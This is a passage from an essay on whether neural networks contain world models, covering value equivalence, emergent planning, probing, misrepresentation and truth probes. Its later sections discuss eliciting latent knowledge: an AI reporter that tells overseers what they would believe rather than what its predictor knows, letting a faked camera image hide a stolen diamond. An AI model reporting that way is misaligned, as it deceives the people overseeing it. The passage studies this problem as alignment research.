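Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave the idea behind MuZero a general form in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Let v(s′) be how good it is to be in state s′. Let P be the true probabilities of moving between states and P̂ the model's. If the model predicts immediate rewards correctly, it is value equivalent to the environment, in a simplified version of their definition, when

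Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every v in some chosen set, where each sum runs over the possible next states.

For example, suppose an action leads to room X, worth 10, half the time and to room Y, worth 0, the other half. In the model, the action always leads to room Z, worth 5. The expected value is 5 in both cases, so an agent that plans with this model will value the action correctly, even though the action never leads to Z in reality.

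*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a survey from October 2026, notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. That allows for omissions, as when a road map leaves out trees, but a value-equivalent model can also include connections that don't exist. The usual defence of structural representation says that a closer match to the target brings more success, but correcting the model's layout of the rooms in this example would not improve the agent's choices. The agent exploits the match between the model's values and the real ones, not between the two layouts.

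That changes when the agent has more goals. If its goal is to reach Y, v is 1 for Y and 0 for the other rooms. The true chance of success is 0.5, but the model gives 0. In general, setting v to 1 for a single state and 0 everywhere else reduces the equation to P(s′ | s, a) = P̂(s′ | s, a). A model that is value equivalent for every such goal must therefore have all the right probabilities. So value equivalence requires less resemblance only to the extent that the range of goals is narrow.

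MuZero's model seems to be narrow in this way. Jinke He and colleagues, in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), found that it was poor at evaluating ways of playing unlike those it had trained on. Dreamer's model learns from more information because it is also trained to reconstruct what the agent observes. Hafner and colleagues found that this reconstruction contributed more to Dreamer's performance than predicting rewards did.

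### Maps and plans that nobody designed

Some agents develop maps or plans even though their designers gave them no model or planning component. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained agents to reach a given point in a simulated building while sensing only their own movement, so the agents had to discover walls by bumping into them. In new buildings they reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time, drawing on memories of roughly the last thousand steps.

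Wijmans and colleagues then gave the first agent's final memory to a second agent, which had to make the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts that skipped the first one's detours. Probes could also decode a rough floor plan from the memory. The shortcuts are better evidence than the floor plan because they show that a system can act on what the memory contains. But the memory had largely lost places that the first agent visited only on detours, so it was closer to a record of useful routes than to a survey of the building. Li and colleagues see such maps as close in spirit to the static world models they define. These experiments did not require an agent to run its map forward.

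Agents that play Sokoban provide evidence that a network can run a world model. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studied an agent whose network passes its activations through the same layers several times before each move. They trained probes on these activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes showed routes forming over several passes, before the agent had moved. When they edited the activations to encode another route, the agent tended to follow it. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra passes before its first move.

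Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced how a similar network extends these routes. Small sets of weights extend a planned route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from its destination, and so act as a model of what a push does.

This is the strongest case so far of a network that meets Shea's conditions without a hand-designed planner. The network uses a relation between the codes for neighbouring squares in the same way all over the board, which researchers have not found in Othello-GPT. It also works out pushes that it hasn't made. However, the network is convolutional, so its designers laid out its units in a grid like the puzzle's and made it apply the same weights at every position. Training only taught the network to use the match between neighbouring units and neighbouring squares, which was already part of the design.

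### Can we prove that capable agents have world models?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. The paper defines a world model as an approximation P̂ of the probability P that an action takes the environment from one state to another.

Their theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, and the agent observes the state fully. The agent receives a goal and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine P̂ with an error of at most

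√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101. If P is only 0.01, the limit on the error when n is 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing much about rare events.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals that can't both be met. Suppose a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7, and the agent will pull it ten times. The agent can aim for either at most k openings or more than k, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. The chance of at most six openings is about 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is about 0.62. An ideal agent will therefore aim for "more than k" when k is six and "at most k" when k is seven. We can infer from this switch alone that the probability is between roughly 0.65 and 0.74.

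Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state or choose actions partly at random, and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

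The theorem rules out the trivial cases that are a problem for Conant and Ashby's theorem. An agent that always did the same thing would fail to reach most goals. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that has to reach each goal with its next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. As with value equivalence, having many goals forces a match with the world.

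But extracting a model from an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent exploits an internal structure. Richens and colleagues say they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". The estimate of 0.7 appears in the observer's calculation, and the agent may have no vehicle that represents it. A table listing the right action for each of the ten choices about the lever would pass the same test.

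A defender could reply that no real agent could store such a table. With 20 states, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ordered lists of ten states to visit, so an agent that can handle them all must compute its answers from something more compact. This is a good argument, but it goes beyond the theorem, whose proof uses only n composite goals for each probability. It also doesn't establish what the more compact thing is, which could be a grid of linked squares or a list of separate transitions.

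To find out, researchers have to intervene on the agent's internal state. Richens and colleagues worry that this is circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such an edit means assuming it already has a causal model. That objection would be fair if researchers took sensible adaptation for granted, but the Sokoban experiments tested for it, and the agent could have ignored the edited route.

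### Maps, orreries and simulators

None of this shows that sequence models run anything. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) described a scale from look-up tables through maps and orreries to simulators, and placed language models "somewhere between maps and orreries". Models higher on the scale answer more questions but take more work to build and set up. On this view, being a model is a matter of degree, and a static structure can be a world model even though its user must work out what happens next.

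Some of Andreas's evidence for the lower grade comes from editing experiments. When researchers changed a language model's representation of Sundar Pichai to make him head of Apple, its representation of Google did not change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged. A simulator would have worked out the consequences of the edit.

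The evidence for something like an orrery comes from texts in which things change. In one experiment, language models processed instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, and a linear probe then predicted the contents of each beaker from the models' activations. The probe was right for about 76 per cent of beakers, while guessing that nothing had changed was right for 63 per cent. Andreas accepts that a model could achieve much of this result by detecting which beakers the text says someone has emptied. Later researchers made a harder version of the task, and models whose training data included computer code could still track the changes.

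Othello-GPT also goes beyond a map, since it updates its board after every move. But it gets those moves from the input, whereas the Sokoban agent ran its model forward itself. Choosing a legal move doesn't require Othello-GPT to work out where that move would lead, and the board experiments did not test whether it does.

There is less evidence at the top of the scale. Melanie Mitchell wrote in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that there was little sign of detailed causal simulation in language models. Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested for this in *LLM world models are mental*. They gave four models the drawing code for pulley systems and asked by what factor each system reduced the force needed to lift a weight. The best model was right 26 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing among the five possible answers. The models' estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys, a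 summary statistic that correlates with the right answer. The models could usually tell a working system from a jumble of parts, but they did no better than guessing when they had to tell it from a system whose parts were all connected but transferred no force to the weight.

Those four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results provide little evidence about current ones. The transformer that predicted orbits well but got the forces wrong is more informative. It suggests that a network can predict motion, as an orrery does, without representing the forces a simulator needs. Liu and colleagues' version did represent Newton's force, so transformers can in principle learn it.

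Andreas expected language models to move up the scale when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps, and they now routinely do both. A model can write a program that simulates the motion of the planets, make the Sun five per cent heavier in it, and run it to answer the question that no orrery can. The simulator is then in the program, which anyone can read, and the correct answer doesn't show whether the network could have simulated the planets' motion by itself.

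## Can a network's model be wrong rather than absent?

Craik expected every model to break down somewhere. So when a network names the wrong city or makes an illegal move, it may have a model that is wrong at that point, or it may have no model at all. These two cases are hard to tell apart on structural accounts, because what a structure represents then depends on what it matches.

The misprinted map puts Cedar too close to Alder, so that all three points are less than 4 cm apart. It no longer matches Alder, Birch and Cedar, but it perfectly matches any three towns that all lie within 40 km of one another. If a structure represents whatever it matches, the misprinted map is an accurate map of those other towns, and no map can ever be wrong.

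### Degrees of error

Cummins avoids this result by separating the target from the content. The driver is using the sheet to get around Alder, Birch and Cedar, so the sheet is wrong about those towns even if it fits three others. Error also comes in degrees on this view. The misprinted sheet is right about two of the three pairs of towns, so it is a better map than a sheet that is right about only one.

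However, a map can be partly accurate by chance. If we tossed a coin to decide whether to mark each pair of towns as near, we would expect to get half the pairs right. The number of correct pairs also depends on which point stands for which town, as swapping two labels on the correct map showed. So something besides the match has to determine both the target and the pairing of points with towns, and a network has no printed labels to fix that pairing.

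Shea looks for the answer in the system's history and does not require the match to have been exact. Suppose a certain delay between the firing of two of a rat's place cells corresponds to a distance of 10 cm. This correspondence can help explain the rat's efficient routes even if the two places were only roughly 10 cm apart while it was learning. If an experimenter then adds a wall that lengthens the walk to 60 cm, the same delay misrepresents the distance.

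Once rough correspondences count, there are countless candidates, because a slightly different scale would map the same delay to 9.8 or 10.3 cm. For Shea, the content comes from the correspondence that best explains how feedback stabilised the behaviour, which isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Several scales may explain this equally well, and Shea accepts that the content is then indeterminate between them. Very small errors then disappear, because a delay whose content is indeterminate between 9.8 and 10.3 cm isn't wrong about a distance of 10 cm.

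### Errors that pay

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that theories of this kind can't account for useful errors. In the example Shea discusses, an animal represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, so it runs faster and is more likely to survive. But if content depends on what made the behaviour successful, the animal's state seems to represent the correct distance of 30 feet, which would mean there was no error.

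Shea accepts this conclusion when the state only controls the animal's escape, because nothing then supports reading it as 20 feet. If the same state also guided the animal in throwing stones, and the stones landed 20 feet away, the throwing would support that reading while the escape supported a different one. Shea argues that the simple brain systems the theory covers don't have conflicting uses of this sort, though human beliefs might.

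The theory allows an animal to be wrong most of the time. Prey animals often bolt at harmless noises, but the habit persists because on rare occasions there was a predator. The state that makes them bolt can therefore represent a predator even though it is usually mistaken.

Networks may be more vulnerable to Peacocke's objection than Shea's simple systems are. A language model can use its activations for a city to answer questions about distance, climate and travel time, and training might reward a distortion that helps with one kind of question and harms another. Researchers could test for this by correcting the activations and checking whether some kinds of answer improve while others get worse.

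### Harding's test

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for a network to represent a property. The network's activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property on a particular input. If the activations carry no information about the property across the whole range of inputs, the network doesn't represent it. If they do carry information, but later layers treat an input as having the property when it doesn't, the network misrepresents that input.

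Harding's example is BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would edit the activations so that the outputs of part-of-speech probes move closer to "noun". If the misrepresentation caused the mistake, BERT should then assign the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

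Harding measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Here the true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability the probe gives "noun". An edit that raised q from 0.1 to 0.8 would lower the divergence from 2.30 to 0.22. The edit has to do this for every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how later layers extract the part of speech. It must also leave the readings of other properties almost unchanged, or the sentence might pass for some unrelated reason. Harding treats this as an ideal that real experiments can approximate by using several probes and a limited list of other properties.

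Even a careful edit might just make BERT more likely to accept ungrammatical sentences in general. A useful control would be to test the edit on a sentence that is ungrammatical even when "waltzes" is a noun, which BERT should still reject.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto who holds the compass backwards will reliably get lost, so failure doesn't imply a bad map. This is a good reason not to infer misrepresentation from failure, but Harding's test doesn't rely on that inference. Correcting an accurate map changes nothing, so this failure rightly wouldn't count as misrepresentation under the test.

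### Four explanations of a wrong turn

Error analyses often skip this step. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), for example, classifies illegal sequences of chess moves as failures to track the board. Such sequences have at least three other possible explanations, which are easier to see in an example from navigation.

Suppose a network steers a van through a town with a grid of streets. It receives only the starting point, the destination and the moves so far. The van starts at junction (2, 2) and goes north, north and east, which takes it to (3, 4). The network's next output is "east", but a river blocks the way east from there. The road east from (3, 3) is open.

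The network's activations may encode the wrong position, (3, 3) instead of (3, 4), and later layers may choose a turn that would be fine from (3, 3). Or the activations may correctly encode (3, 4), but later layers may output "east" because that turn often follows "north, north, east". A probe could also misread the activations, for instance by reporting (3, 4) when the ones that later layers use encode (3, 3). Finally, the network may not track the van's position at all and may choose each turn from the last few turns.

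A probe reading of (3, 4) on the failed trip would rule out only a wrong state, so researchers also need two experiments on successful trips. In one, they edit the activations to move the probe's reading to another junction and check whether the next turn suits that junction. In the other, they replace a whole layer's activations for the latest turn with those from another trip to the same destination. If the layer encodes position, activations from any two trips that have reached the same junction should have the same effect, even if the van took different routes.

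| Explanation | Does editing the probe's reading change the turn to suit? | Do trips that reach the same junction have the same effect when copied? | Result on the failed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is wrong | yes | yes | the probe reads (3, 3), and correcting it gives a legal turn |
| The state is right but misused | yes | yes | the probe reads (3, 4) |
| The probe misreads the state | no | yes | the reading is unreliable |
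| There is no such state | no | no | the reading is unreliable |

A good probe can still misread an unusual trip. If it reads (3, 3) and correcting the reading doesn't help, researchers should compare it with other probes fitted to different trips and also check the network's street plan. If the network turns east at (3, 4) regardless of how the van got there, it may represent the van's position correctly but the river incorrectly.

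The Manhattan taxi model would be a good subject for these experiments because a probe could usually identify the current intersection, even though the model rarely completed a trip with detours.

### Illegal moves and the boards behind them

Balogh and Jelasity took the illegal chess moves that their networks made when an opponent tried to mislead the probe that decoded the board, and counted how many would have been legal on the decoded board. Some of the networks had learned only to predict moves, while others had also learned to make the board readable to a linear probe.

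| Training games | Trained on moves only | Also trained to make the board readable |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| 10 million random games | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| 16 million games between people | 19.3% | 2.3% |

For the networks trained on the most games, at least four-fifths of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board the probe read, so errors in that board cannot explain those moves. Either the networks misused a correct board or the probe read a copy that they didn't use. Balogh and Jelasity favour the second explanation, partly because the changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's reading were almost at right angles to those that would most improve the predicted move. But their probes read only the last layer, so a board in an earlier layer could still have been wrong.

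The percentages also need a baseline, which could be the figure for randomly chosen illegal moves. A board that is wrong about one square makes only a few illegal moves legal, so even 14 per cent could be far more than we would expect by chance. This comparison would show whether mistakes in the decoded board help explain the mistakes in play.

Othello-GPT's top prediction is almost always legal, but *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent by move 58. Probes could also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could identify whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs or was out of turn. The paper did not test whether the network uses this information. It would also be hard to call the network's board wrong after an illegal move, because the rules don't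 define what the board should then be.

A network that doesn't act on information isn't necessarily misusing it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), probes perfectly separated legal boards from boards that no game could reach, partly because of simple differences in counts. The models still proposed moves on the unreachable boards, but nobody had trained them to do anything else.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports errors that look more like a wrong state. When asked to evaluate rotated chess positions, language models gave 818 replies that rejected a position on the grounds that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. In 444 of the 500 positions, the rotation had put the white king on one of the two rows furthest from its starting row, so the models may have been relying on where kings usually stand. But this evidence comes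 only from the models' replies, and the reason a model gives may not be what caused its answer.

### Right answers inside wrong ones

More detailed evidence comes from a simpler task, remembering which words were paired. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 language models lists of eight nouns, each paired at random with an action word. After 64 random tokens, they asked which action went with one of the nouns. The pairs were new on every trial, so the models could not have memorised them in training.

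Fourteen of the models gave enough wrong answers to examine. When they answered wrongly, a probe found the right action 29 per cent of the time for the median model, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight actions. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe's reading tended to change to match, so the probe was not just picking out a word from the list.

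The researchers then intervened wherever the probe and the model disagreed, pushing the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. In some models it also changed many correct answers to incorrect ones.

When a model answers wrongly but a probe decodes the right state from its activations, this does not establish that the model had the right state and misused it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the right answer is A or B, and the activations always encode which. The model gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, so the probe is right on every error. Yet the scores contain the same information as the activations,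 so none of it was lost on the way to the output. The activations also never change the answer, so it is doubtful that the model was using them to choose one. Evidence from errors therefore needs support from the model's successes, where researchers can test whether the same state controls the answer.

The same study shows why a successful repair can also mislead. It compared copies of the language model Pythia-1.4B saved at different stages of training and counted how many failures each kind of push repaired.

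| Training step | Failures | Repaired by pushing towards the right answer | Repaired by pushing towards the probe's answer | Repaired by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, pushing the activation towards the right answer fixed 80 per cent of the failures. But in another set of trials at the same step, the probe found the right answer on only 23 per cent of the model's errors, compared with 17 per cent by guessing. There was little sign that the model had stored the pairs. The push was half as long as the activation and pointed towards a particular answer, so it may just have promoted that word. An edit can therefore look like Harding's correction even if there is no representation to correct.

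By the last step, the probe was right on 83 per cent of the model's errors, which makes misuse more plausible. Even then, Ravulapalli and Chadha detected no advantage in decoding the answer from the model's final activations rather than its scores.

### States that change

Models may fail in another way when the things they read about change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts in which someone puts things somewhere, removes them or moves them. They found that language models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is known, rather than updating a representation of the world's state as they process the text.

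To handle removals, the models use a tag that suppresses an item globally. If the tag suppressed "apple" everywhere, for instance, a model could make mistakes about a second box that still had an apple in it. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed them in the models' behaviour, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the tag. This is good evidence that the models had no running state that could be wrong, because it also explains what they do instead.

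It also affects how we should interpret probes. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) distinguishes between what a decoder can read from a single activation pattern and what it pieces together across several sentences. A decoder that combines sentences may construct a running state that the network never had.

For facts about places, the closest thing to Harding's test is an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They pushed GPT-Neo's activations for cities towards the true coordinates, but its answers barely improved. If wrong coordinates had caused many of its mistakes, the correction should have fixed more of them. The model may instead have been misusing good coordinates, or not using the ones that the probe read. A fairer test would count only the cities that the model had originally got wrong.

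### How bad can a map be?

Low accuracy does not by itself make a map useless. Suppose a map marks towns as near each other when they are far apart, and as far apart when they are near. It is wrong about every pair, but a driver who knew this could use it just as effectively as a correct map. If a network used such a structure successfully, then on Shea's account the structure would correctly represent which towns are far apart. A map made by tossing a coin for each pair would get about half the pairs right but would be useless. The baseline for accuracy is therefore the score a structure would get with no information about the region.

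The score should also cover only the relations that the system's task depends on. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, and the map would not count as misrepresenting on those trips under Harding's test, because correcting the side streets would not improve them. The map explains the driver's success on the highways despite its low overall accuracy, but it would not explain how a driver reached the right address on a side street.

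Accuracy above chance is still not enough, since Williams points out that a match can be a coincidence or a by-product of some other match. Mistakes can provide further evidence. Someone who plans a trip with the 1930s map of the London Underground will change trains unnecessarily between Euston and Oxford Circus. We would expect that change from the old map but not from the layout of today's Underground, so it is evidence that the traveller is using the old map. Similarly, if researchers reconstruct a street plan from a network and find a street that doesn't exist, they can give the network trips on which that street would be a short cut. If the network tries to take it, the false street explains a mistake that an accurate plan could not. If the network never does, the street is probably an error in the reconstruction.

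## What would it mean for a network to know more than it says?

In the word-pair experiments, a probe could sometimes read the right action from a model's activations when the model gave the wrong one. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about a more serious gap, where a system might use a fact to make predictions or plans but not report it when people ask. They call such facts latent knowledge.

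### A vault and two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes in the video so far from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

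Some actions might produce a good video without protecting the diamond. A thief could swap the diamond for a convincing fake or put a picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor's internal computation must contain some information about the trick, or it could not have predicted the video. They therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses that computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

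People can supply correct training answers only when they can tell what happened, so the reporter has to be trained on easy cases. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. A human simulator infers from the predicted video what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
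|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | an obvious photograph | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect photograph | the diamond | no | yes |

The training examples can include cases like those in the first three rows, where the two reporters agree. If people mislabel some of these cases, training will even favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes. So here too, giving the answer a reviewer approves of can conflict with telling the truth.

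Christiano and colleagues considered many methods for favouring the translator and found a way for each to fail, although some of these methods would make the simulator harder to learn. One is to penalise complexity, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor's own model is large enough, translating it could be even more complex.

Another idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute the theft before the later video, so the translator could answer earlier than a bad reporter that predicts what a viewer would think. The counterexample is a skilled thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, a viewer is certain to think the diamond is safe, but the theft is not yet certain. The bad reporter could therefore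 say "yes" before the translator had enough information to say "no".

### What the vault problem assumes

The problem assumes that the predictor contains a structure corresponding to the vault, and that its predictions succeed because of this match. In the main test case, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of linked variables in which the probabilities for one variable depend on the values of others. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another might be the voltage on a wire. Such a predictor would have a runnable world model.

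The problem also assumes that human concepts correspond to parts of this model. People might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z). A translator could check each position until it found the diamond, then report which of those places it was in. In announcing its report, the Alignment Research Center said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

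Finally, researchers need a way to distinguish the structure that represents the vault from the one that represents human beliefs about it. The two match whenever people are not fooled, so a good match in ordinary cases can't show which one a reporter uses. Similarly, the line from Cairo to Oslo could match latitude, winter cold or patterns in text.

Even an excellent predictor might not keep track of the diamond. Suppose a thief permanently fixes a perfect photograph in front of the camera. The video will now be the same whether the thief takes the diamond or leaves it. The two histories are predictively equivalent, like the tosses of the silver and copper coins, so an optimal predictor could treat them alike, representing the photograph but not the theft. Christiano and colleagues offer a partial answer. They think it would be enough to ask whether the video shows what is really happening.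 The predictor would need to track the diamond itself only if the diamond could affect a later frame, as in their example of a thief who puts up a fake screen that later rips.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a real network would be messier than a Bayes net and might rely on heuristics or use different models in different situations. They doubt that this would make an honest reporter any easier to train. But this messiness also affects whether the network has any knowledge to report. Suppose the predictor has a separate rule for each familiar action, much as Othello-GPT has separate rules for separate lines. One rule might be "after lever 12 moves, the picture stays the same". This rule predicts the right video whether lever 12 locks the diamond in place or slides a photograph in front of the lens, so the predictor doesn't need to represent the photograph. If it doesn't, even an honest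 reporter would have no knowledge of the photograph to translate, though the plan would be just as dangerous.

A predictor that uses scattered rules can get an event's visible consequences right without representing the event. This weakens the usual evidence that a model knows better than it says, which is that it correctly predicts those consequences while saying that the event did not happen. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter's wrong answer as a failure only if the model knows the answer is wrong, and they think the model is most likely to know this in such cases.

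A predictor could also have one coherent model that divides up the world differently from the way people do. It might use atoms where people use solid objects, or predict society from large-scale trends without referring to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about differences so messy that people would not recognise the predictor's categories as abstractions. Some function might still map the predictor's states to "the diamond is in the room", but it could be extremely complicated. Sutter and colleagues' results with untrained networks showed that a complicated enough mapping can do the computation itself. It would then be hard to say whether the predictor knew where the diamond was or the reporter had worked it out.

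### A map is not yet a belief

To believe something, a system must represent it and also treat it as true, so even a perfect model of the vault would not by itself be a belief about the vault. The system runs its predictor on every plan it considers, including plans it rejects. When it considers letting a thief in, the predictor may represent a vault without a diamond, but this doesn't mean the system believes the diamond is gone. Cummins's chess program likewise represents a position several moves ahead without treating it as the current one.

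Goldstein and Levinstein therefore separate the two questions. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but inconclusive evidence that the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires. Others think we don't need to look inside the models. As Millière and Buckner explain, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that if a chatbot really answers questions, it must have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. That approach offers little help with latent knowledge, because there we have reason to distrust the answers.

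Economists can measure people's beliefs by paying them for accuracy. If someone announces that a claim has probability x, they receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who wants to make as much money as possible on average should announce the probability they actually believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can't pay a language model, so they propose looking for an internal representation of truth. By this they mean a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four standards, which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

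- **Accuracy:** the tag tracks the truth.
- **Coherence:** the tags are logically consistent, so a sentence and its negation don't both count as true.
- **Uniformity:** one method of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the tag when it produces its output.

None of these standards requires a structural representation. A system could meet all four, and so have something like beliefs, with a long list of sentences marked "true" or "false", even if nothing in the list was arranged like the things the sentences describe. A network could also have a structural representation without having beliefs.

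### Looking for truth without labels

If people don't know what happened in the vault, they can't label the answers for a probe to learn from. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that doesn't need labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's activations for both versions. From each version's activations they subtract the average for all the "yes" versions or all the "no" versions, to remove the effect of the word itself. They then train a probe to turn the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "yes" and "no" versions are true. For each question, the training penalty is

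(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.5 to both versions has a penalty of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.01.

CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations did not fall, which suggests that the model still carried information about the right answers.

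However, the penalty doesn't depend on which answer is true, so giving 0.1 to the right answer and 0.9 to the wrong one is penalised the same as the reverse. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling of the two groups gave the higher accuracy, so the method could not score below 50 per cent. A probe that tracked popular opinion could also be perfectly consistent and confident, if most people accept one answer to each question and reject the other. The human simulator in the vault example gives this kind of answer.

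Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make this objection general. For any sentence x and property P,

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

The probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its opposite add up to 1, just as those of "true" and "false" do. But this example works only if the probe treats negated sentences differently, because when a truth is little known, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. Popular opinion alone is the more troubling rival to truth because it doesn't need this special treatment.

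Probes can learn to treat negated sentences differently. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30B, the penalty was low but the accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average of 0.97 and sentences with it 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect the word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the assumption that once researchers remove the most obvious difference between the two versions, the next most prominent one will be knowledge. CCS finds a consistent way to divide sentences but doesn't look for a structure that represents a domain, and further tests have to show whether that division reflects belief.

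### Truth directions

Training probes on labelled statements doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also repeated an experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained probes on statements labelled true or false. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

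| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on the originals and on negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes did worse than guessing on negated facts, so they must have learned something that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. Other properties are harder to rule out. A probe might detect whether a statement is both true and easy to check online, or both true and socially acceptable to assert. Researchers can label only statements they are sure are true or false, and on those statements such properties may coincide with truth.

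Even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes, since the model may not use what the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The predictions are excellent, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had more success using simple, unambiguous statements and larger models. A probe might detect probable text rather than truth, so they included sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though "France" is the most likely country to come next. For negated statements about cities, truth and the text's probability had a correlation of −0.63, so a probe that tracked probability would tend to get these wrong.

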